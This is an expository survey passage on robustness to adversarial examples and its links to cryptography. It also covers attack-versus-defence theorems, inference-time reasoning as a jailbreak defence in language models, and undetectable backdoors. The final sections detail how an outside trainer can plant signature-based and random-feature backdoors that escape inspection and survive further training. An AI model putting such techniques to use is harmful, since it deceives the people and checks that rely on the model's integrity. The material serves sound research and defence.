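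The altered examples form two distributions, one for each class. These distributions must be far apart because the robust classifier distinguishes them, but no efficient learner can do so reliably. Cryptographers already knew how to build a one-way function from such a pair.

The function's input is all the random choices needed to pick a task, generate a training set, generate one more example from either class, and run the attacker on it. Its output is the training set and the altered example, without that example's label. The function is easy to compute. Given this output, an inverter would pick at random among the inputs that could have produced it, each of which includes a label for the altered example.

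An efficient classifier has a short description, so by Bubeck and colleagues' theorem about lists, a modest training set contains enough information to label the altered example with about 90% accuracy. A randomly chosen input that fits the output therefore has the right label with a probability of at least about 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. An efficient inverter would then be a learner that beats the 60% limit, so no efficient inverter exists. A standard construction then gives a function for which finding even one fitting input is infeasible.

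The argument requires that a computer can efficiently generate the tasks and examples. Degwekar and colleagues mention this condition in their overview of the proof but leave it out of the formal theorem. The condition matters because the task built from a random function g is hard without any cryptography. Real data probably meets the condition. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) points out that every distribution that occurs in practice meets it if computers can efficiently simulate physical processes.

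The same connection holds for ordinary learning. In the 1990s, Blum, Furst and colleagues built cryptographic tools from learning problems that are hard on average (*Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*). Hirahara and Nanashima constructed strong learning algorithms that would work if one-way functions did not exist (*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, 2023).

### When the task gives public-key encryption

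One-way functions are enough for two people who already share a secret key to encrypt their messages. Public-key encryption also works between people who share no secret key, because anyone can encrypt with a published key and only the receiver can decrypt. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from one-way functions alone.

Some hard robust-learning tasks would provide a way to encrypt messages. To send a bit, the sender generates a fresh example of class 0 or class 1 and applies the adversarial attack to it. The receiver decrypts the bit with a robust classifier, which an eavesdropper, like any learner facing the task, cannot find. In general this gives only weak encryption, in which the receiver may misread a tenth of the bits and an eavesdropper may guess 60% of them correctly.

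The scheme requires that the sender can generate fresh examples and that the receiver can create the task together with its robust classifier. The parity task meets both requirements. The receiver publishes the disguised checks and keeps the sparse ones secret, and the sender transmits a codeword, or its opposite, with 331 random flips. This closely resembles an encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003, and the security proof is the same.

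### The optimistic reading

Degwekar and colleagues call their result a win-win because either an efficient learner can find a robust classifier for a task, or the task is a new source of cryptography. They would be very surprised if a natural task such as classifying images yielded public-key encryption, or even one-way functions. They therefore suggest, "perhaps uncharacteristically for cryptographers", that whenever a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm for finding one also exists, but researchers haven't discovered it yet.

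The argument is weaker for photographs than it first appears. A hard photograph task would give only a one-way function. It would not give public-key encryption, because nobody creates the world's photographs together with a secret robust classifier, even though diffusion models can now generate fresh examples, at least approximately. Public-key encryption from photographs would be astonishing, since cryptographers know only a few ways to build it, most of them from highly structured mathematics. But there are plenty of candidates for one-way functions, including many problems with little structure. It would not be so strange if a process as complicated as making a photograph were infeasible to reverse.

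The theorem also requires one attacker who defeats every efficient learner without looking at the learned classifier, whereas real attackers usually tailor their changes to one network. If one fixed attacker limited every efficient learner to about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the current record, while the original label remained recoverable 90% of the time, an inverter would score at least 0.9², or 81%, and the same proof would give a one-way function. But the 75% comes from attacks designed against the record-holding network, so even if no learner ever did better, a one-way function would not necessarily follow.

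Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. For any time limit T, they can combine tailored attacks into one attacker that defeats every classifier running within T. But that attacker may need more time than T, whereas a one-way function must be computable in some fixed polynomial time and resist every inverter that runs in polynomial time. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so a nearly universal attacker is conceivable. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues later derived a related cryptographic object from attacks that fool every defender.

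The allowed changes must also be fixed in advance. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) describes a problem that a small classifier can solve robustly if the measure of distance is known beforehand, but not if someone chooses it after training.

The theorem does not apply to tasks that are hard only in the worst case. Worst-case hardness is enough to defeat a learner that must handle a whole family of tasks, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes the average-case hardness that cryptography provides as stronger than a lower bound on learning requires. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that robustly training ordinary ReLU networks is hard in the worst case, but this result does not give a one-way function because it does not establish average-case hardness.

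Finally, an algorithm that is efficient in the theoretical sense may still be too slow to use. If its running time grew as the tenth power of the input's length, processing one CIFAR-10 photograph would take more than 10³⁴ steps. Even if the optimistic reading is right, the undiscovered algorithm could be that slow.

### Evidence since 2019

Researchers can only guess from the evidence whether natural tasks have cryptographic hardness, and later work has found it in some simple ones. Bruna and colleagues studied mixtures of Gaussian distributions, which statisticians have used since the 1890s. They proved that even estimating the density of such a mixture is as hard as solving certain worst-case lattice problems on a quantum computer, although the distributions in their hard cases barely overlap. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) proves a similar result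 for a single artificial neuron with periodic output, if the data contain a little adversarial noise. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), if certain proposed public-key encryption schemes are secure, it is infeasible to learn functions that depend on only about log n of their n input bits. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) finds lattice-based hardness even in random projections, a routine way to compress data.

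Cryptographers have since built public-key encryption from a close relative of Bubeck and colleagues' task with thin Gaussian layers, and this also supports the win-win theorem. Gupte and colleagues cite the scheme in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022).

These results weaken the intuition that cryptography appears only where someone has put it. But they are poor evidence about photographs, because the hard cases need special arrangements, such as evenly spaced layers along a secret direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that such a lower bound is only as strong as its cryptographic assumption and the distribution the scheme generates.

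*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) provides the best recent support for the optimistic reading. It considers inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and classifiers for which an input falls within distance r of the boundary between the classes with probability at most Kr. A known algorithm could already match the accuracy of the best such classifier to within ε by fitting a polynomial to the labels and using its sign as the prediction. But the resulting classifier may not be robust, because a polynomial can change sign in many places.

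Searching directly for a polynomial that barely changes near typical inputs is infeasible, since even finding a polynomial's largest value near a given point is NP-hard in the worst case. Lange and colleagues instead add a coordinate a that stands for distance, and require the polynomial Q(x, a) to rise at least as fast in a as in any direction of x. Moving x by r then cannot raise Q by more than increasing a by r does. The difference Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) therefore limits what an attacker can achieve, and the algorithm can keep it small on average without ever searching for an attack. (The condition holds only approximately, so the algorithm also smooths the polynomial.)

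The resulting classifier is nearly as accurate as the best one in the class, and the probability that an input lands near its boundary is at most a constant times Kr. If Kr is no larger than about ε, the running time is roughly d to the power K²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the lower bound for statistical query algorithms that aim only for accuracy, so requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the running time. But the running time is enormous even for K = 1 and ε = 0.1, where the exponent is about 100. Photographs are also not Gaussian, so Lange and colleagues still describe robustness for large modern systems as far out of reach.

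## Defences that rely on the attacker's limited computing power

Degwekar and colleagues' tasks are hard because the learner has limited computing power. Real attackers also have limited computing power, and cryptography relies on this. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could read a long message encrypted with a short key by trying every key, but the encryption works in practice because no eavesdropper has that long. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could be safe in the same way, with adversarial examples that exist but that no efficient attacker can find.

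The defences that hid the gradient had relied on a similar idea, but without any proof that the search was hard, and attackers soon found other ways to search. For some tasks no such proof is possible. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, who co-wrote the paper, had already shown that an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples if the coordinates of an input are independent and the attacker may change a small fraction of them.

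### Signed inputs

Garg and colleagues define success through a game, as cryptographers do. A challenger trains a classifier and draws a new input x with label y. The attacker sees x and y, may query the classifier, and returns an input x′ that differs from x in at most b bits. The attacker wins if the classifier gives x′ a label other than y. The classifier may also output "tampered", which defeats the attacker if the input was changed but counts as an error if it was not.

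The construction starts from any task and any classifier for it, however vulnerable. For each input x, the designer generates a new pair of keys, signs x with the secret key, and attaches the signature and the public key. An error-correcting code protects the public key. The new classifier decodes this key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs the old classifier's label for x. Otherwise it outputs "tampered".

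Suppose the inputs are black-and-white digits of 784 pixels, and flipping ten pixels can fool the old classifier. The signature has 384 bits, and the encoded public key has 10,000 bits and can be recovered after any 1,000 flips. An efficient attacker with 1,000 flips could redraw the whole digit, but the old signature would no longer match, and making a new one would require forgery. Substituting a public key whose secret key the attacker knows would take more than 1,000 flips. Changing only the signature would leave the digit unchanged. The attacker therefore gains almost nothing beyond the old classifier's ordinary mistakes.

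With unlimited time, an attacker could flip the ten pixels, try the 2³⁸⁴ possible signatures until one fits, and replace the old signature with it. This takes at most 394 flips. In general, the new classifier withstands efficient attackers who flip a constant fraction of the bits, while an unlimited attacker needs only the flips that fooled the old classifier, plus at most one flip per bit of the signature. Signatures can be very short compared with the input if one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert.

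The protection has other weaknesses. The classifier gives no answer if one pixel is flipped, whether by an attacker or a faulty scanner. Because anyone can generate keys, an attacker allowed to replace the entire input can sign an altered digit with a new key, and the classifier will accept it.

Some systems cannot refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues mention a system that has to classify a traffic sign in real time. They therefore give a second construction in which the classifier always outputs a label. Inputs with label 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if it finds at least one valid copy. Turning a 1 into a 0 means spoiling every copy, which takes too many flips, and turning a 0 into a 1 means forging a signature. An unlimited attacker can forge one and overwrite a single copy, so the classifier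 is wrong on half of all inputs. But here the label says only whether the input has a valid signature, so the construction no longer protects a classifier for some other task. (Goldwasser and colleagues later used signatures for the opposite purpose, to plant backdoors.)

### Protection of this kind requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose an unlimited attacker can fool a classifier on 40% of inputs, but no efficient attacker can fool it on more than 10%. Anyone can then generate hard puzzles by training the classifier, drawing a labelled input, and writing a logical formula whose variables are the bits of an altered input x′. The formula is true exactly when the alteration is allowed and x′ fools the classifier. About 40% of these formulas have a solution, but an efficient algorithm can solve at most 10% of them.

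To sharpen the difference, they generate a large batch of formulas and ask for solutions to a quarter of them. Nearly every batch has enough solvable formulas, yet an efficient algorithm must fail on at least about a tenth of the batches. Combining many batches into one puzzle makes the algorithm's chance of success negligible. The argument requires that a computer can efficiently generate the task's inputs.

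Such protection is therefore possible only if some problems in NP are hard on average, so it would be impossible if P equalled NP. The puzzles are less useful than a one-way function, because whoever generates a puzzle may not know its solution. Degwekar and colleagues obtained one-way functions from tasks that are hard to learn robustly, but Garg and colleagues leave open whether their kind of robustness also yields one-way functions.

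Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that their signature construction modifies a natural task. The first open question in their conclusion is whether unmodified image classification allows the same protection. They are hopeful because the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, which leaves room for adversarial examples that an efficient search would miss. Ordinary image networks show little sign of this, since gradient attacks fool them almost every time, but adversarially trained networks may be different. Methods that certify robustness assume an attacker who finds every adversarial example that exists, and Garg and colleagues suggest that these methods might prove better bounds if they assumed an efficient attacker instead.

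### An attack on every defender, or a defence against every attacker

Garg and colleagues built one task where limits on the attacker's computing power help the defender. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) studied what happens in every classification task when one side has much more computing power than the other. They modelled each side as a circuit of logic gates and measured its size by the number of gates, which roughly corresponds to running time. The attacker may submit any input, however different from a natural one. In return, the defender may flag an input as suspicious.

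A transferable attack generates inputs that defeat every defender up to a given size. Each defender mislabels a substantial share of these inputs and flags them about as often as it flags natural inputs. A defender may do anything within its size limit after seeing the input, including training a new model.

In an adversarial defence, the defender moves first. The defender publishes a classifier that is accurate on natural inputs and a rule for flagging suspicious ones, but keeps some of the rule's data and random choices secret. For every attacker up to a given size, either the classifier must label most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or the rule must flag them at a different rate from natural inputs. An active defence also publishes a model, but it computes its final answer after the attacker's input arrives.

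The main theorem covers every classification task that a circuit with well below √S gates can learn in the ordinary sense. Each such task has either a transferable attack of size about S that defeats all defenders of size well below √S, or an adversarial defence of size about S that withstands all attackers of size well below √S.

If S is 10¹², then √S is a million. The theorem also divides by a logarithm, so the attack defeats defenders of up to about 25,000 gates, or the defence withstands attackers of up to about 19,000 gates. If the ordinary learner has an error of 1%, the attack makes every such defender wrong on at least 10% of its inputs and changes the defender's flagging rate by less than one percentage point. With the same learner, the defence has an error below 25% on an attacker's inputs, unless its flags reveal the attacker.

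For the last condition, the theorem guarantees a difference in flagging rates of only 0.005 percentage points, which could take hundreds of millions of inputs to detect. The definition also doesn't limit how often the rule flags natural inputs.

### The contest as a game

The proof uses a table with a row for every attacker of a certain size, a little below √S, and a column for every defender of that size. Each entry is the defender's score against that attacker, a suitably weighted sum of the chance of labelling the input correctly and the difference in flagging rates. The defender tries to maximise the score and the attacker tries to minimise it, so this is a zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a game has a definite value if both players may choose at random. The attacker has a mixture of rows that holds every defender to that value or less, and the defender has a mixture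 of columns that guarantees at least that value against every attacker.

These mixtures might contain a huge number of circuits, but Richard Lipton and Neal Young showed in 1994 that a small random sample from the best mixture does almost as well against every opponent. The sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of opponents. There are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits with s gates, so a sample of about s log s circuits is enough. A single circuit containing the whole sample has about s² gates, ignoring logarithms, and this squaring produces the gap between √S and S.

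If the value of the game is low, the attacker's sampled mixture is a transferable attack. If the value is high, the defender publishes an ordinary classifier and uses the sampled mixture of defenders to check it. The defender secretly flips a coin to choose whether the check flags the inputs that the mixture flags or the inputs on which the mixture and the classifier disagree. If an attacker finds inputs that fool the classifier, the mixture either flags them at an unusual rate or labels many of them correctly, because it scores well against every attacker. In the second case, the mixture disagrees with the classifier more often than it does on natural inputs, and the check can flag those disagreements.

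Squaring the budget takes a lot of computation in practice. To withstand an attacker who can perform 10¹⁵ operations, a few seconds' work for a fast processor, the theorem requires a defender who can perform roughly 10³⁰, the same impractical number that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10. A defence that needs far less computation may exist for a particular task, but the theorem does not provide it.

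### Tasks with an attack, and tasks with a defence

Gluch and colleagues use public-key encryption to construct a task that has a transferable attack. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit y, and an encryption of y. The true label is the encrypted bit, so an ordinary learner can output y. The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts an independent random bit in place of y. No efficient defender can decrypt the label or tell whether the two bits match, so every such defender is wrong about half the time and has no reason to flag the input.

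A designer can also modify any existing task to allow such an attack. The designer attaches an encrypted 0 to every natural input, and defines the true label as the original label if the encrypted bit is 0 and the opposite label if it is 1. This changes nothing for natural inputs, but an attacker who attaches an encrypted random bit makes the label unpredictable. As in Garg and colleagues' construction, the result depends entirely on the added part. If the original task were to tell horses from ships, a clear photograph of a horse with an encrypted 1 attached would have the true label "ship".

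Other tasks have a defence that works even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, and the label is 1 for numbers at or above a hidden threshold and 0 for the rest. After 1,000 random examples, the defender can narrow the threshold to a range of about 2,000 numbers. The published classifier can be wrong only inside that range, so the defender flags every input there. This flags about 0.2% of natural inputs, but it catches every input that the classifier mislabels.

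Głuch and colleagues had shown more generally that tasks with bounded VC dimension have defences against all attackers. A transferable attack therefore requires a task whose VC dimension is not bounded, as well as the cryptographic hardness that they had shown such attacks imply.

### The watermark that dropped out

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, an earlier paper by Gluch and three other researchers, has a weaker theorem that allows a third possibility. Under this theorem, every classification task has an adversarial defence, a transferable attack or a watermark. A watermark here is a backdoor that a model's owner plants to recognise copies of the model.

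For example, a company trains an accurate classifier and keeps a secret list of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If a rival offers a suspiciously similar service, the company submits the listed inputs to it. A rival that trained its own model independently, with resources like the company's, can answer nearly all of them correctly. A rival that copied the company's model and has far less computing power will get too many wrong, because it can't repair the model or tell the test inputs from natural ones.

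Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable task has an attack or a defence when the stronger party has about the square of the weaker party's computing power. The third possibility, a watermark, is then not needed to cover every task, although they also describe tasks that have both a watermark and a defence.

The newer paper's example of a transferable attack also needs only ordinary public-key encryption. The earlier example used fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Cryptographers believe this requires a stronger assumption than public-key encryption does.

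### Answering after the input arrives

The first version of *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compared detecting a malicious input with mitigating it, which means answering correctly anyway. Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a classification task allows detection exactly when it allows mitigation. This equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, in which an input can have many correct answers. They constructed a generative task that a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection. The revision of October 2026, with Anastasiia Struss as third author, instead treats mitigation as an active defence and compares it with publishing a fixed model.

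In one of the revision's two generative tasks, the training examples contain digital signatures that neither side can forge. Each input has a level ℓ and includes a proof that someone knows ℓ different signatures. The proof does not reveal the signatures. A correct answer proves knowledge of at least ℓ + √ℓ signatures. Half of natural inputs have level 1, a quarter level 2, and so on, so high levels practically never occur. Half of the inputs are encrypted. A model can compute an encrypted answer to these but cannot see their level.

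A limited number of training examples contains a limited number of signatures, so a model trained on them must fail above some level. The attacker finds that level by feeding the model's answers back to it. Each correct answer is also a valid input of a higher level, so the inputs get harder until the model gets one wrong. The attacker then submits a fresh encryption of that input, which looks to the defender like any other encrypted input. Gluch and colleagues prove that an attack of this kind gives every fixed model an error of about 1/4 or more, without noticeably changing how often the defender flags inputs.

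An active defence can answer almost every such question. Suppose it trains on a million examples and keeps 250,000 signatures, and the attacker may draw up to 250,000 examples. The attacker cannot create a question above level 250,000, and a proof that answers a question at that level requires 250,500 signatures. Once the question arrives, the defender draws 4,000 new examples, takes 500 new signatures from them, and produces the proof. Publishing that proof in advance would not help, because the attacker could turn it into a question of level 250,500. The guarantee covers only one exchange, because an attacker who received the proof could use it to make a harder question, and the defender would need more new signatures to answer it.

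The other task replaces signatures with the steps of a long calculation that parallel processors cannot speed up much. An input gives the state of the calculation after ℓ steps, and a correct answer gives a state at least √ℓ steps later, with a short proof that this state is correct. During training, the defender can run up to about S steps and store some of the states, but the attacker can supply inputs whose correct answers lie beyond the last stored state. An active defence continues from the state in the input, which takes little more than √S steps, or about a million if S is 10¹².

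The theorem about this second task applies only to published models that use far fewer than √S steps on each input. A published model allowed more steps could continue the calculation in the same way, so the advantage comes from doing more computation on each input. In the signature task, the advantage comes from collecting new data after the input arrives, and the attack works on any efficient published model, even one that takes much longer to answer.

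The calculation task also shows that the attack-or-defence theorem does not hold for generative tasks when the gap in computing power is smaller than quadratic. The task has no adversarial defence of size S, because a published model that uses limited computation always fails somewhere, and no transferable attack of size about S, because a defender who continues the calculation answers correctly. It is not known whether the theorem holds when the gap is larger.

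In classification, an active defence has no comparable advantage. Each input has only one correct label, so if the active answer differs from the published classifier's label, at least one of them is wrong. The defender can flag such disagreements, which turns any active defence into an ordinary adversarial defence with about the same total computation. In a generative task, two different answers may both be correct, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

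These results need much stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. Both generative tasks use a special form of homomorphic encryption that lets the attacker decrypt the model's answers to test questions, while the defender still cannot read the final one. The signature task also needs short proofs that reveal nothing about the signatures behind them. The calculation task needs a problem that parallel computing cannot speed up much, and proofs that a computer can update after every step. Gluch and colleagues say they wanted to show that fixed models have this limitation, and did not try to find the weakest sufficient assumptions.

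### Reasoning models

Gluch and colleagues present the separation as formal support for an experimental result about language models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before answering. They did not adapt the models to the attacks or give them adversarial training for the tests. Letting the models reason for longer made them more robust to many kinds of attack, and in many cases the attacker's success rate fell towards zero.

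However, longer reasoning did not reliably help when the attacker could make the model reason less or divert its reasoning into something useless. It also failed when an attacker could exploit ambiguity in what the model's rules forbade.

Gluch and colleagues report that later experiments narrowed the result further. Tong Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit depends on hiding the model's reasoning from the attacker, and that longer reasoning can make a model less robust if the attacker sees it. Tavish McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that extra computation helps mainly on inputs for which training has already made the model robust. For image classifiers, Francesco Croce and colleagues had reported in 2022 that defences which adapt to each image did no better than fixed ones against attacks designed for them, although they needed more computation. This finding fits the theorem's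 distinction between generative tasks and classification, but the experiments tested only small changes to images, while the theorem allows arbitrary inputs.

The mechanism in the theorem is also quite different from letting a model reason for longer. In both constructed tasks, the active defence ignores the published model when it answers. It collects new signatures or continues a calculation, and its answer includes a proof that the work is correct. A language model's reasoning uses what the model learned in training, usually has no such proof, and can itself be attacked. McDonald and colleagues' finding suggests that this dependence on training matters in practice. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether any task exists where a robust answer must build on the trained model.

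## Planting a backdoor that no efficient test can find

An attacker who trains the model has far more power than one who only sees the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company, which they call Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications it held back, but these cover only typical inputs. Snoogle could plant a backdoor that guarantees approval for any application after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the requested amount. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise refuse.

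Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability so that it covers every efficient detector, not only those that already exist.

### What counts as undetectable

An honest trainer runs an algorithm called Train, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h. A dishonest trainer runs another algorithm, Backdoor, which returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. A third algorithm, Activate, takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ close to x that h̃ labels differently from x. All three algorithms must be efficient.

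The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from Backdoor and the classifiers from Train are computationally indistinguishable. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only submit inputs and receive outputs, while the stronger white-box undetectability covers tests that get a complete description of the classifier, including every weight. In both cases the backdoored classifier must be as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise a test could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Activated inputs must therefore be extremely rare among natural ones.

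A separate property, non-replicability, means that seeing the backdoor used does not teach an observer to use it. In the definition, the observer chooses many inputs, receives their activated versions, and then tries to produce a new pair of close inputs that the classifier labels differently. Most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which the observer could find without seeing the backdoor used. The definition therefore requires only that the observer do hardly better than someone who has the classifier but has never seen an activated input.

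### A backdoor made from signatures

A simple backdoor can use a checksum. Snoogle divides the coordinates of the input into 100 groups and picks a secret string of 100 bits, one for each group. The altered network counts the non-negative coordinates in each group and checks whether the count's parity (odd or even) matches the group's bit. If all 100 match, the network gives the answer that Snoogle has encoded in the sign of one chosen coordinate. Otherwise it answers as before. A given input matches a random string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but Snoogle can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. However, anyone who reads the network finds the string and can do the same.

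A digital signature solves this problem. Snoogle generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, and treats every input as a message w, a single bit y and a block σ as long as a signature. The backdoored classifier is then

h̃(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 1, signs w together with y, and writes the signature into σ.

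The input must have room for the bit y and the signature. A form with a name and a few numbers is too small. But suppose each application includes a photograph the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 colour values, and a signature has 512 bits. The lowest bits of 513 colour values can then hold y and the signature, and everything else in the application is the message. Activating the backdoor changes each of those values by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would notice.

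Black-box undetectability follows from the security of the signature scheme. The classifiers h and h̃ can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. If an efficient test could submit such an input, someone who knows only the public key could forge a signature by building h̃, running the test on it, and searching the test's queries for a valid signature. The signature scheme rules out such forgeries, so, except with negligible probability, the test receives the same answers from h̃ as it would have from h.

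The argument holds even if the test can read the code of h̃, because the code contains only the public key. An engineer at the bank who discovers the signature check still cannot find an application whose outcome it changes.

The proof doesn't depend on what h is or how Snoogle trained it. Snoogle can add the backdoor to any finished classifier whose inputs are long enough, without seeing the training data. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

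The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing activated applications does not help the bank make new adversarial examples. Suppose the bank uses 1,000 activated applications to make a new adversarial example. If the new example contains a valid signature, the bank has forged a signature, which a good scheme prevents even for someone who has seen many signed messages. If it contains none, the 1,000 applications were no help, because the bank could have generated its own pair of keys, put its own public key into the classifier, made 1,000 activated applications itself, and run the same procedure on those.

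This backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because an inspector may recognise the signature check, which honest training does not produce. Goldwasser and colleagues made the check less conspicuous by using a lattice-based signature scheme. A four-layer network of threshold units and sine functions, run alongside the original, can verify these signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that the combined network looks like a trained one, and they left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Later work used obfuscation to hide such checks in deep networks.

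### Further training

Training the classifier further on the bank's own data usually won't destroy a backdoor made with the signature construction. The check finds no valid signature on any application the bank can produce, and changing the check's weights slightly does not alter that. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves them as they are.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can protect a whole network in this way. The trainer places three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that takes a majority vote of their yes-or-no answers. Changing a single weight can affect at most one copy, so the other two keep the majority answer the same. The derivative of the output with respect to every weight is therefore zero, and gradient descent changes nothing, whatever loss the bank chooses. The new network is about three times as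 large and one layer deeper.

A careful bank could get around this protection by changing many weights at once, for example by adding noise to all of them. The theorem doesn't cover such changes, because derivatives describe what happens when one weight changes slightly. The bank might also become suspicious if the network never changes, no matter how long it is trained.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

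The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a learning method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier is a network with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Hidden unit i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of their coordinates. Training finds a weight wᵢ for each unit, and the classifier answers with the sign of the total Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

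Snoogle runs this algorithm on the bank's data as the bank specified, but draws the vectors gᵢ differently. It picks a secret key k, then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is extremely close to half an odd number, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds k to the input. This shifts the angle in every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign.

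For example, suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 and ⟨g, k⟩ is 3.5. The unit's output changes from cos 36°, which is 0.81, to cos 1,296°, which is −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign in this way, so the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. This works for whatever weights training produces, even if the bank insists on a method designed to make the last layer robust. It can fail only when the total is so close to zero that the tiny deviations from exact halves matter. The theorem assumes that the trained classifier's totals are far enough from zero to avoid this.

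The vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to k, but they look like ordinary Gaussian vectors to a bank that inspects them. These are the Gaussian pancakes that Bruna and colleagues studied, shifted by half the spacing between layers. If the bank had an efficient test that could tell Snoogle's classifiers from honest ones, anyone could use it to detect the layers. They would take vectors of unknown origin, use them as the gᵢ, run the ordinary training algorithm, and apply the test to the resulting classifier. Gaussian vectors would give exactly an honest classifier, and layered vectors would give exactly a backdoored one. By Bruna and colleagues' theorem, such a test would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Demanding the training data and all the random numbers would not help the bank, because the argument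 already allows the test to see them.

Snoogle keeps the changes to the input small by hiding the layers in a few randomly chosen coordinates and filling the others with ordinary Gaussian numbers. With 10,000 coordinates, the key might change 100 of them and have a length of 20. But the proof relies on the difficulty of a problem in 100 dimensions instead of 10,000, so it guarantees less security when the key changes fewer coordinates.

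Cryptographers have faced this kind of sabotage in their own field. Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator that turned out to have a backdoor.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements the construction in Python with ordinary scientific software. The main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key that changed 10 of them, and 1,200 hidden units. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for an honest one. Adding the key changed 87% of the backdoored classifier's answers. Requiring ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ to be within about 0.001 of an exact half, instead of 0.1, raised this to above 99%.

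Six standard statistical comparisons found no significant difference between the backdoored classifier and an honest one. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because none used lattice methods to search for hidden layers, and Collins and colleagues do not claim that the problem is hard at such small sizes. The experiment does show that someone with ordinary programming skills can build the backdoor.

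The random-feature backdoor has a weakness that the signature backdoor does not. Activation always adds the same vector k, the key, so anyone with the original and activated versions of one input can subtract to find it. A customer of the profile-cleaning service could use the key to start a competing business. If the bank had the customer's original application on file, it could also find the key, then prove the sabotage by showing that every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is almost exactly half an odd number. Collins and colleagues point out that repeated use might also show up in the bank's records as the same shift in many unrelated applications, even though examining the classifier itself would reveal nothing.

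### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues built a second white-box backdoor, this one for networks whose hidden units are ReLUs. Each unit outputs ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ if that value is positive and 0 otherwise, and the classifier outputs yes if the units' average output exceeds a threshold. An honest trainer again draws the gᵢ from a standard Gaussian distribution. Snoogle draws them with extra variance along a secret direction s that has only a few nonzero coordinates.

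Finding such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. In the range that Snoogle uses, an efficient test for the extra variance would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to detect whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected nodes in a random network. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the group is small enough.

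To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds a multiple of s to the input. If the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ have standard deviation σ, the average output of the units is σ/√(2π). For an ordinary input of length 1, σ is 1 and the average is about 0.40. Suppose the variance along s is 1.5 instead of 1, and Snoogle adds 2s. The variance of ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ rises to about 1 + 4 × 1.5 = 7, and the average output rises to about 1.06. If the threshold lies between the two averages, the answer changes from no to yes. The backdoor works only in this direction, which is the one loan applicants want. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the use of sparse PCA to image classifiers that someone else has already trained.

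The secret direction gives Snoogle only a small advantage in this example, because anyone can also raise the variance to about 7 without the key by adding 2.45 to a single coordinate.

### How much the key is worth

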